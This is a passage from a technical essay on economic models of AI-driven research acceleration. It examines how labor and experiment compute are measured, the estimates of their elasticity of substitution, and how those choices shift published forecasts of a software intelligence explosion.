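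The figure of 1.29 also depends on how fast OpenAI's largest runs grew. If they only doubled each year, the number of near-frontier experiments rose, and the result falls to 0.53. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r are too high if past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs. To correct for this, Forethought multiplies its estimate by 9/16, a factor based on two measures of progress in image recognition. The same correction would reduce 1.29 to 0.73.

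Even without these problems, the result of 1.3 depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which implies that every doubling of the number of AI researchers raises research input by the same percentage, even if millions of them already share the same few experiments. If labor and experiments are complements, the gain from each doubling shrinks toward zero, and a high r cannot make up for it. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ to be close to zero when they use the frontier-relative count. Theirs is the only published estimate of σ for this measure, and it contradicts the Cobb-Douglas assumption.

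## Does the choice change how far labor can replace compute?

Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu published the first estimates of σ for AI labs, and their result depends largely on how compute is measured. With raw compute they get 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments they get −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, hiring more researchers without running more experiments adds nothing.

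### Reading σ from lab budgets

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how labs respond to prices. A lab pays a wage w to each of its H human staff and a price p for each FLOP of experiment compute K. With the production function that allows any σ, the cheapest way to get a given amount of research satisfies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

The slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the two ratios is therefore an estimate of σ.

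Subtracting ln(w/p) from both sides puts the same condition in terms of budgets:

ln(pK/wH) = constant + (σ − 1) · ln(w/p)

The left side now compares spending on compute with spending on staff. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a lab with σ above 1 spends a larger share of its budget on compute, and a lab with σ below 1 spends a smaller share. Davidson explained the raw-compute result in these terms in a comment on an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that compute had become cheaper but labs had not moved their budgets toward labor. Whitfill agreed.

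### Four labs, 2014 to 2024

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one lab in one year.

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff, so they track growth in research labor accurately only if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant. The most reliable wage data come from the financial statements of DeepMind (through 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit). Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental rate of the chips each lab was probably using by the number of operations those chips can perform. They estimated training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for all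 the notable models a lab trained in a year, and repeated the previous year's figure when a lab released nothing major.

They call experiment compute, which they fixed at one third of training compute for every lab and year, the coarsest of their variables.

One critic pointed out that this method puts OpenAI's research compute at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2023 and 2024, which would have cost about $30 million, although OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an error in the level doesn't matter by itself. If true compute is always the same multiple of the estimate, the error changes the constant but not the slope. The estimate of σ is biased only if the multiple changed as relative prices changed. Whitfill added that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the results.

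### The estimates

The table gives the main estimates and the paper's checks, with standard errors in parentheses. When the data include several labs, the regressions control for permanent differences between them.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
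| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The row without 2024 tests the assumption that AI systems did no research work during the period. The instrument is the general local wage for skilled workers, which should affect what a lab pays its researchers without reflecting how productive they have become.

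These standard errors leave out most of the guesswork in the data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in each variable, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 (raw) and 0.42 (frontier). The raw estimate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.9, and the frontier estimate could be as high as 0.7. The raw estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

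The two measures give different answers because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of an experiment rose. An experiment here is a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs, which grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. A rising share suggests that labor and compute are substitutes if compute got cheaper, as it did per FLOP, and complements if it got more expensive, as it did per experiment.

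### A count that could not change

The frontier version of the regression adds the training compute T:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T

Because K is always one third of T in the data, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by construction. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The regression cannot show how labs adjusted their number of experiments, because that number does not vary in the data.

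It also puts the same variable on both sides of the equation. The ln T on the right differs from the ln K on the left only by a constant, so headcount is the only thing left to explain. A σ of −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, a lab facing wages 1% higher relative to compute prices had about 0.1% *more* staff. That is weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

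Random errors in training compute make this worse. They enter both sides of the regression, which pulls the coefficient on ln T toward 1 and the estimate of σ downward. Since staff and relative wages both rose over the period, large enough errors would push the estimate below zero, which the economic model does not allow.

This also weakens an argument for preferring the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on prices. When they added it, the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But because K is fixed at a third of T, the added variable is part of the outcome, and noise alone could produce a large fall.

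### Adjusting for better algorithms

The adjusted measure entered the debate in the same forum discussion, where Davidson repeated the argument that better algorithms allow more experiments, so the production function should contain A · K instead of K. Whitfill agreed and noted that the raw estimate would then be wrong, because the price of useful compute had been falling faster than the price of a FLOP. Whitfill reran the regression, assuming that A doubled every eight months, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10.

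That would turn strong substitutes into slight complements, although 0.89 is not statistically different from 1. But the calculation appears to apply the adjustment in only one of the two places where it belongs. If research input is F(AK, H), the lab's cost-minimizing choice satisfies

γ · A · (AK)^(−1/σ) / [(1−γ) · H^(−1/σ)] = p/w

The numerator is the gain from one more FLOP, the denominator is the gain from one more employee, and γ is the weight on compute. Multiplying both sides by A · w/p and rearranging gives

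(AK/H)^(1/σ) = [γ/(1−γ)] · (Aw/p)

ln(AK/H) = constant + σ · ln(Aw/p)

So A appears on both sides of the equation. Better algorithms reduce the price of a unit of useful compute and give the lab more units. Whitfill's comment adjusts the price but leaves K/H unchanged, and describes the original equation as "missing an A on the relative prices". The paper's robustness check with an adjusted compute price gives the same 0.89, and its description mentions only a change to prices. In that check the frontier estimate also moves slightly, from −0.10 to −0.13. It should not have moved, because A cancels out of the frontier-relative count.

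Putting A on the left as well raises the estimate. If compute per employee, relative prices and A all grew steadily, the correction follows from the two published numbers. The growth of K/H was 2.58 times the growth of w/p and 0.89 times the growth of Aw/p. Relative prices therefore account for 0.89/2.58, or 35%, of the growth of Aw/p, and algorithms account for the other 65%. The corrected σ is a weighted average of the raw estimate and 1:

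σ = 0.35 × 2.58 + 0.65 × 1 ≈ 1.5

This is a new calculation based only on trends, and Whitfill and Wu do not report it. The full regression could give a somewhat different number, and anyone could run it because Whitfill has posted the main data file. A result below 1 is unlikely because it would require algorithms to account for less than about 11% of the growth of Aw/p. Chip prices and wages would have to have moved more than eight times as fast as an A that doubles every eight months.

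### Why budget shares decide the result

The trend calculation works for any measure of compute. Let s be the growth rate of compute spending relative to staff spending, and let q be the growth rate of wages relative to the price of one unit of compute input. The budget version of the cost-minimizing condition then gives

σ = 1 + s/q

The choice of unit changes q but not s, because a lab spends the same amount however an analyst counts its experiments. Adjusting for algorithms makes q larger and moves σ closer to 1 without crossing it. If the largest runs grow faster than compute gets cheaper, counting near-frontier experiments makes q negative and moves σ to the other side of 1. If budget shares are stable, s is zero and σ is 1 under every measure.

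The two published estimates imply that wages rose by 0.55 log points a year relative to the price of a FLOP, and that compute spending rose by 0.87 log points a year relative to staff spending. The first column of the table uses both figures. The second column replaces 0.87 with 0.45, which is how much faster OpenAI's compute spending grew than its headcount after ChatGPT, assuming constant wages. The last row assumes that the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year.

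| Measure of experiment compute | σ if s = 0.87 | σ if s = 0.45 | σ if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Adjusted, κ = 0.37 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted, κ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Frontier-relative | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first column is hard to believe. Growth of 0.87 log points a year means compute spending rose 2.4-fold a year relative to staff spending, or about 6,000-fold in a decade. At that rate, a lab that reached OpenAI's 2024 budget would have spent about 0.02% as much on research compute as on salaries in 2014. The likely cause is the assumption that experiment compute always equals a third of training compute, which ties it to the size of a lab's published models. Those models were tiny in 2014, but the lab was still running experiments.

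If the true shift in budgets was smaller, every estimate would move closer to 1. Labor and raw compute would be weaker substitutes than the estimate of 2.58 implies, and labor and near-frontier experiments weaker complements than the estimate of −0.10 implies. The choice of measure would still determine whether the estimate is above or below 1, but Cobb-Douglas would be a better approximation than either published figure suggests.

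All of this assumes that labs change their budgets in response to prices, which another commenter on the forum doubted. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. By the commenter's estimates, the ratio of the two gains was nine times what the budget implied. Whitfill replied that OpenAI's reported spending on salaries was 70% of its research compute spending, not the 28% the commenter had assumed. With the 70% figure, the ratio is still about 3.6 times what the budget implies.

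Several things could keep a lab from choosing the cost-minimizing mix of labor and compute. Some labs get compute through partnerships with cloud companies, perhaps not at market prices. Fast-growing labs may be limited by how quickly they can train and manage new staff, not by wages. Labs also buy chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready for when AI can do research.

The estimates also describe what happened when labs hired more people. They do not measure the effect of researchers thinking faster or having better ideas, because Whitfill and Wu treat all labor as identical. If faster or more capable AI researchers get more out of each experiment, labor could replace compute more easily than estimated.

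### When σ decides whether progress accelerates

The raw and adjusted tests for a software intelligence explosion agree under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), but not for other values of σ. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for raw compute, assuming that hardware is fixed and that AI systems can completely replace human researchers.

When σ is above 1, labor can eventually replace additional compute. Research input then grows in proportion to A, and progress explodes if λ > β. At σ = 1, the condition for an explosion is (1−ε) · λ > β. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input, however many AI researchers the lab runs. The growth rate of A can then keep rising only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

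Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. Evidence from other industries supports their view, since according to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady progress requires ever more research effort, which corresponds to a positive β.

Davidson's reply was that better software multiplies both inputs. If I is the compute that runs AI researchers, in units of one researcher's needs, the equation becomes

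dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(AK, AI)^λ

Doubling both inputs doubles F, so A can move outside the brackets:

dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ) · F(K, I)^λ

When hardware is fixed, F(K, I) is constant, so the growth rate of A rises whenever λ > β. This condition doesn't depend on σ, because when experiments and researchers multiply at the same rate, neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and it doesn't matter how well one can replace the other. Ord derives the same exponent, 1 − β + λ, for a model in which labor is the only input.

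If the pass-through κ is constant but less than 1, experiments multiply more slowly than researchers. With σ below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits research input, which then grows like A^κ. The table gives the resulting conditions, with β always measured in the same units as research input.

| Measure of experiment compute | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (κ = 0) | β < 0 | (1−ε) · λ > β | λ > β |
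| Partly adjusted | κλ > β | (1−ε+κε) · λ > β | λ > β |
| Fully adjusted (κ = 1) | λ > β | λ > β | λ > β |
| Frontier-relative, largest run fixed in FLOP | β < 0 | (1−ε) · λ > β | λ > β |

The last row changes if the lab instead holds the capability of its largest run fixed. The number of near-frontier experiments then grows in proportion to A, and the condition becomes λ > β for every σ.

Removing the compute bottleneck does not make an explosion likely, because ideas still get harder to find. At κ = 1, the returns to research r must exceed 1 for an explosion, which would require OpenAI's efficiency to have improved about 33-fold a year. At κ = 0.37 and σ below 1, r must exceed 1/0.37, or 2.7, and even fiftyfold yearly gains would imply an r of only 1.8. Those gains would pass the Cobb-Douglas test at any κ.

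### How far away is the ceiling?

These conditions concern the long run. A σ slightly below 1 puts a ceiling on research input, but that ceiling may be very high. If compute's initial share of research spending is γ and experiments stay fixed, unlimited labor can multiply research input by at most

γ^(−σ/(1−σ))

With γ at two thirds, the ceiling is 1.5 times the initial research input at σ = 0.5 and about 27 times at σ = 0.89. With λ = 0.6, a 27-fold increase in research input would make progress about seven times faster. With γ at one half, the ceiling at σ = 0.89 would be about 270 times the initial research input. At σ = 0, the ceiling equals the initial research input, so extra AI researchers have no effect.

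So even if 0.89 were the right estimate of σ, AI research could speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. Whether σ is near 0.9 or near 0 matters much more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

Whitfill also accepts that σ may not be constant. If it falls as AI labor grows, progress could accelerate at first and then slow once σ drops below 1. Estimates from the past decade are weak evidence of whether this would happen, because full automation would raise the ratio of labor to compute far beyond anything labs have experienced.

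### If experiments and researchers improve at different rates

Davidson's argument assumes that one number, A, describes the efficiency of both experiments and AI researchers. Another forum commenter objected that, over time, experiments would probably gain less from better algorithms than AI researchers would. According to a later comment in the thread, the two may improve at different rates because most experiment compute may go to training, while running AI researchers is mostly inference. The same commenter added that experiments might shift toward inference as labs spend more of their compute on producing data, which could bring the two rates closer.

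Davidson agreed that the two need not move together and proposed a separate equation for each:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^(1−β_exp) · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · I)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1−β_cog) · F(A_exp · K, A_cog · I)^λ

Here A_exp is the efficiency of experiments and A_cog is the efficiency of cognitive labor, meaning the work of AI researchers. Each has its own β because the difficulty of finding improvements may rise faster in one area than in the other. Whitfill worked out the conditions for A_cog to explode when σ is below 1, and Davidson restated them more simply. Either λ must exceed both β_exp and β_cog, or β_cog must be negative, which would again let human researchers cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, λ needs to exceed only one of the two βs.

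The two kinds of efficiency can therefore improve at different speeds without preventing an explosion, as long as returns are high enough in both. Whitfill concluded that whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements matters only when just one of the two areas could sustain an explosion, and called this an update.

For example, let λ = 0.6, β_exp = 0.75 and β_cog = 0.4. The returns are then 0.8 for experiments and 1.5 for cognitive labor. If σ is below 1, experiments limit progress and there is no explosion. If σ is above 1, cognitive labor is enough to cause one. If σ = 1, an explosion requires the average of the two returns, weighted by ε and 1−ε respectively, to exceed 1. With ε at two thirds, the average is 1.03, which is just enough.

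A constant pass-through is a special case of this model, in which the returns for experiments are κ times the returns for cognitive labor. The MIT experiments on small models found a κ of 0.37, which suggests that the two returns could differ greatly. But those experiments covered only one kind of training run, and nobody has estimated β_exp for the mix of experiments that a frontier lab runs.

### When the scarce input becomes less important

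So far, the weights on labor and compute have stayed fixed. Tadepalli shows that if research depends less and less on the scarce input, an explosion is possible with σ below 1, even if that input never grows. In that model, the scarce input is human labor, and AI takes over a growing share of the many complementary tasks that make up research.

An explosion then requires two things. The supply of AI labor must grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, and the share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. If that share falls by μ percent when A rises by 1%, the second condition is

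λμ > (1−σ) · β

The closer σ is to zero, the faster the human-only share has to shrink for an explosion to occur. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli estimates that the share shrinks at 3.45 times the required rate. Recalculating with σ at zero gives about 1.35 times the required rate, so on these central estimates even perfect complements would not prevent an explosion. Learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

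Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so these figures are not direct evidence about a shortage of experiments. Escaping such a shortage in a similar way would require AI researchers to answer more and more questions without running experiments, for example by reasoning from theory or reusing old results. How quickly that could happen is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the 2014 to 2024 budget data, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

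## What do published models assume?

Published models of AI progress often leave experiment compute out of research input. Those that include it and give a unit use raw FLOP.

The oldest model in the table comes from Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast (2025) is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, is a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. A dash means that published summaries of the model don't specify that point.

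| Model | Hardware in the forecast | Research input | Experiment compute | Same measure in estimate and forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Grows | Many inputs, including hardware research and compute spending | — | — |
| Eth and Davidson for Forethought (March 2025) | Fixed | Number of researchers | Not in the estimate of r | Yes for labor; a shortage of experiments is a separate obstacle |
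| *GATE* (March 2025) | Grows with investment | — | — | — |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | — | Human research time, divided by estimated speed-ups from AI | Allowed for in the speed-ups | — |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought (August 2025) | Fixed | Labor and experiment compute, equally weighted | Raw, not multiplied by A | Partly: r comes from researcher numbers, with a rough correction for compute |
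| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (April 2026) | Grows with the economy | AI labor, equal to compute times A | — | — |
| Ord (August 2026) | Fixed | AI labor, equal to compute times A | No separate term | No estimate of r |
| Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) | Fixed in the calibration | Labor, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by spending | Raw, not multiplied by A | Yes |
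| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Fixed | Human and AI labor | Left out | Yes, for labor |

### Forethought's two models

Davidson's 2023 framework covered hardware research, spending on chips and the partial automation of research. Forethought's two 2025 studies, both co-written by Davidson, cover a narrower case, in which AI has taken over all AI research and hardware stays fixed. The treatment of experiments matters more in this case because a lab can't get more of them by buying chips.

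Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought estimates r from the number of researchers. Its main evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson treat a shortage of experiment compute as a separate obstacle. They suggest labs could get around it because better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. But their estimate of r already includes that gain. It also includes progress that came from having more chips, which a lab with fixed hardware would lose.

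Davidson and Houlden's later model for Forethought includes experiments explicitly. In the notation used so far, its research input is

F = K^0.5 · L^0.5

AI does all the research in this model, so L is proportional to A. The model holds K constant and does not multiply it by A. Progress accelerates if (1−ε) · r is above 1. Forethought's median guess for that product is 1.2, which corresponds to an r of 2.4.

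Forethought reaches 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition estimate of 1.4. It first raises the figure to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements made after pretraining. It then applies the two reductions described earlier, lowering the figure to 3 for fixed experiment compute and to 1.7 for past gains that depended on larger training runs. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 because returns may worsen before AI can do all the research.

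Only the step from 4 to 3 depends on how one counts experiments. With raw compute and OpenAI's growth rates, that step would go from 4 to about 1.6, as noted earlier, and applying the later corrections in the same proportions would give a final value of 0.62. This value is only illustrative, since it combines OpenAI's recent growth rates with older data from image recognition. If labs have had a constant number of near-frontier experiments, the step is unnecessary and the final value is about 1.6. The way experiments are counted could therefore, on its own, move Forethought's median well below or well above the threshold.

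Forethought makes the smaller correction because it thinks extra compute has not allowed more near-frontier experiments. The forecast is consistent with that view if the largest run stays at the same number of FLOP. It is not consistent with a raw measure, which would require the larger correction.

A variant of the model accounts for training time. As progress speeds up, training each new system could take up too much of the time between generations, so labs would have to use some efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the system more capable. Forethought roughly estimates that the pace of progress would double after about five doublings of software without this adjustment, and after six with it, because one doubling goes toward shorter training runs. The results hardly change, with the chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one staying close to 57%.

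### The first jump in speed

Whether compute is counted raw or adjusted for algorithms has no effect on how much progress speeds up at the moment when AI takes over research, because algorithmic efficiency has not yet changed and the same chips support the same number of experiments. The size of the speed-up depends on the weight on compute.

In Forethought's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. With a compute elasticity, ε, of 0.5, the equation gives a factor of 2.8 for the extra researchers and 5.5 for their speed, which multiply to about 15. With an elasticity of two thirds, the factors would be 2.0 and 3.1, and progress would speed up sixfold.

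The AI Futures Project took a more direct approach to the importance of compute. According to Forethought, it interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In the research equation, this means

10^(−λε) = 0.6

so λε is about 0.22. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, the compute elasticity would be 0.37. Forethought's own value of 0.5 implies a 50% slowdown, and the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use implies 60%.

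These answers apply equally to raw and adjusted compute, because the question concerns a cut in compute with today's algorithms, which reduces both measures tenfold. The frontier-relative count also falls tenfold, unless the lab shrinks its largest run too. However, the answers are guesses about a situation the researchers had not experienced.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how AI labor could get more out of limited compute through smaller and better experiments, better priorities and less waste. It put the speed-up at 5-fold for an AI that is a superhuman programmer and 417-fold for one that is a superhuman researcher. These gains come from labor, so an analyst who also included them in the pass-through κ would count them twice.

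### What happens when a model leaves out experiment compute

If compute has grown faster than staff, leaving it out makes research input appear to grow too slowly, which raises r. Under Cobb-Douglas with raw compute, the size of the error is

r_labor / r_raw = 1 + ε · (g_K/g_L − 1)

If compute and staff grow at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and leaving out compute doesn't change the estimate. If compute grows more slowly than staff, the labor-only estimate is too low.

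Tadepalli's model is the clearest example. In it, an explosion happens only if AI labor's efficiency grows fast enough and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough. "Effective compute" means inference compute times efficiency, and the model does not include experiments.

The efficiency returns of 1.07 come from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, in log points a year. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three estimates get a sixth each. They are 0.99 for pretraining language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for gains in language models that do not depend on scale. If the 0.09 estimate were dropped and the other two training estimates got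 a quarter of the weight each, the average would be 1.06 and the returns 1.24.

The condition on human-only tasks uses the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown by 1.93 log points a year and attributes 46% of this growth to software. Combining these figures with data on how long tasks take people gives capability returns of 3.45, and the threshold is again 1. Across many random draws of the uncertain inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of draws, and the efficiency condition is the weaker of the two in 80%.

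If research input includes experiment compute, its growth rate is 1.15, according to Tadepalli's appendix, which combines staff and compute using Ho and Whitfill's weights. With this rate, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, and capability returns fall from 3.45 to 2.58.

But this corrects only the estimate. In a forecast with fixed hardware, AI labor contributes a third of the growth in research input that it would if labor were the only input. If experiments enter in Cobb-Douglas form with raw compute, both figures need to be multiplied by 1−ε, or 0.33. This gives 0.26 and 0.85, so neither condition holds on these central estimates. Allowing for experiments that need less compute in both the estimate and the forecast would not change this conclusion, because the pass-through cancels.

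Tadepalli's simulation uses 1.15 as the upper limit for research input growth, but keeps a threshold of 1 for efficiency returns. If the estimate includes raw experiment compute and the forecast holds hardware fixed, the threshold should be 1/(1−ε), or about 3, so the condition is too easy to meet when the simulation draws a value that includes compute. The staff-only figure is consistent with a threshold of 1 if the number of experiments, measured relative to the frontier, stays constant, but Tadepalli does not make that argument.

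Which staff to count can matter as much. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, compared with about 140% at the leading AI labs. Using the sector-wide rate would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4. That might be appropriate if labs benefit freely from one another's research, but not if most useful results stay secret.

Tadepalli also lists the new estimate alongside published ones, including 1.2 from Forethought and 1.89 from Ho and Whitfill, but these two figures are on different scales. Forethought's 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed experiment compute, so its threshold is 1. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 does not, so they multiply it by about a third before comparing it with 1. Comparing both figures directly with 1 would wrongly make Ho and Whitfill's evidence look more favorable to an explosion.

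Ord also does not include a separate term for experiments or discuss whether to adjust them for better algorithms. Ord does not estimate r, so there is no mismatch between an estimate and a forecast.

Ord's main concern is how long each cycle of improvement takes. If every cycle needs some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain from each cycle, though it can still become very fast. This matters because a lab can use a more efficient training method either to run more experiments at once or to finish each one sooner. Raw compute, adjusted compute and the frontier-relative count all measure how many experiments a lab can run, but not how long it must wait for results.

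### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute and use the same raw measure throughout. Their calibration is a useful test case because the numbers are simple enough to follow each step. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With hardware fixed, progress accelerates if

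r · u · 6.5 > 1

Here u is the growth in research effort when the index rises by one point, measured in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. The 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when training compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the index gains the same number of points when algorithmic efficiency rises by the same factor.

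They assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute each triple every year. Research input then also triples, whatever weight each input has, so r is 1 and the threshold for u is 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

Over a year, efficiency triples and the index gains about 7.1 points. In the past, labs had to triple their staff and chips to make that much progress. If staff and chips stop growing, better AI must triple research effort instead. This requires a gain of about 15% per index point, which is the threshold.

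Current gains appear to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the index had risen by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Both sources measure the productivity of people rather than of research as a whole. If labor has half the weight in research input, a fourfold gain in labor only doubles research input, which lowers the 9% to about 4%.

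### Recomputing it with adjusted compute

To count experiments in fully adjusted units (κ = 1), we need to know how much weight they have. Cunningham and colleagues say that the spending shares are unknown, so take 50% as an illustration. Staff still triples each year. Adjusted experiment compute grows ninefold, because chips triple and each chip supports three times as many experiments. Research input therefore grows by

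3^0.5 · 9^0.5 = 5.2

and r falls from 1 to 0.67. Putting that value into the original condition raises the threshold from 15% to 23%, as though an explosion had become harder to achieve.

The higher threshold is a mistake, because the condition now omits one effect of better algorithms. When efficiency triples, cheaper experiments raise research input by a factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7, even if AI does no research at all. Better AI has to supply only the remaining factor of three. The full condition is

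r_adj · (6.5 · u + 0.5) > 1

With r_adj at 0.67, the threshold for u is 15% again.

The opposite mistake would be to keep r at 1 and still add the gain from experiments needing less compute. It would then seem enough for better AI to raise research effort by a factor of 1.7 a year, and the threshold would fall to 7.7%, below the 9% based on Anthropic's engineers. The same data would therefore appear to show that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

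Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The next table shows the threshold for u at four of these rates, with staff and chips still tripling each year and experiments still given half the weight.

| Efficiency growth per year | r (raw compute) | Consistent threshold | Threshold if the forecast omits cheaper experiments | Threshold if they count twice |
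|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15.4% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13.5% | 21.2% | 5.8% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7.3% | 15.0% | below zero |

A negative threshold would mean that progress could accelerate with no help from AI and no growth in staff or chips. An analyst who gets that result has probably double-counted the fall in compute needed per experiment.

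Efficiency growth can also change the conclusion when the calculation is consistent. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is 7.3%. The 9% estimate of AI's effect on productivity would exceed that, but the lower estimates would not.

The 6.5 is less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it applies to better algorithms only if they help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the MIT experiments contradict this condition. Those experiments are also the main reason to think that κ is below 1, so an analyst who accepts them should question both the 6.5 and the assumption that the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as A rises.

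The main calibration also has no separate term for inference efficiency. An appendix adds one and multiplies inference compute by it, but does not adjust experiment compute in the same way, and the paper does not explain the difference. The two choices are compatible because β can absorb the benefit of experiments needing less compute, both in the past and in the forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate u, which shows why the weight on experiments matters even if the unit does not. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how useful a gain in capability is compared with running more copies. At 0.3, AI researchers would need 51% of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. If experiments took half the budget, even replacing every human researcher would leave the lab slightly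 short. At 0.15, no share of spending would be enough. The calculation leaves out improvements in inference efficiency, which could make up the difference.

### Hiding the choice in a price index

An analyst can also measure growth in research input by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in a lab's total spending. Cunningham and colleagues recommend that labs publish their spending and their own price index, because no existing index suits AI research. The analyst must still decide how to count experiments, because the price of compute depends on whether compute is measured in raw or algorithm-adjusted units.

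Suppose research spending grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 log points, with half of it going to experiment compute. Wages stay the same, and the price of a FLOP falls by 0.30 log points. Research input then grows by

0.92 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 1.07

If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.03. If the index instead tracks the price of a fixed experiment, and experiments benefit fully from better algorithms, that price falls by 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 log points. Research input then grows by 1.62, and r is 0.68.

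Two labs could spend the same money and make the same progress but report quite different returns, because one adjusts its spending by the price of FLOP and the other by the price of an experiment. A published growth rate for "real" research spending would therefore be of little use unless its price index is defined.

### Models in which hardware grows

Forecasts in which hardware grows add another feedback loop. Better AI raises economic output or a lab's revenue, which pays for more chips, and some of those chips run experiments. *GATE* combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of the economy in which investment responds to returns. Experiment compute can then increase even if better algorithms don't reduce the compute each experiment needs.

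Tadepalli takes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 from *GATE*, within a range of 0.17 to 0.83, and reports a value of 0.67 from Davidson's 2023 framework. These numbers describe how well one task can substitute for another, but they are easy to misread as measures of how well researchers can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

The NBER paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek gives a general theory of such feedback loops. As Ord describes it, the paper considers AI that can do research as well as a person, and defines AI labor as compute times efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use its results to derive a condition with three parts, which must add up to more than 1:

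- the effect of better AI on research
- the effect of economic growth on research, through more compute for experiments and AI researchers
- the effect of economic growth on AI capabilities, through more training compute and data

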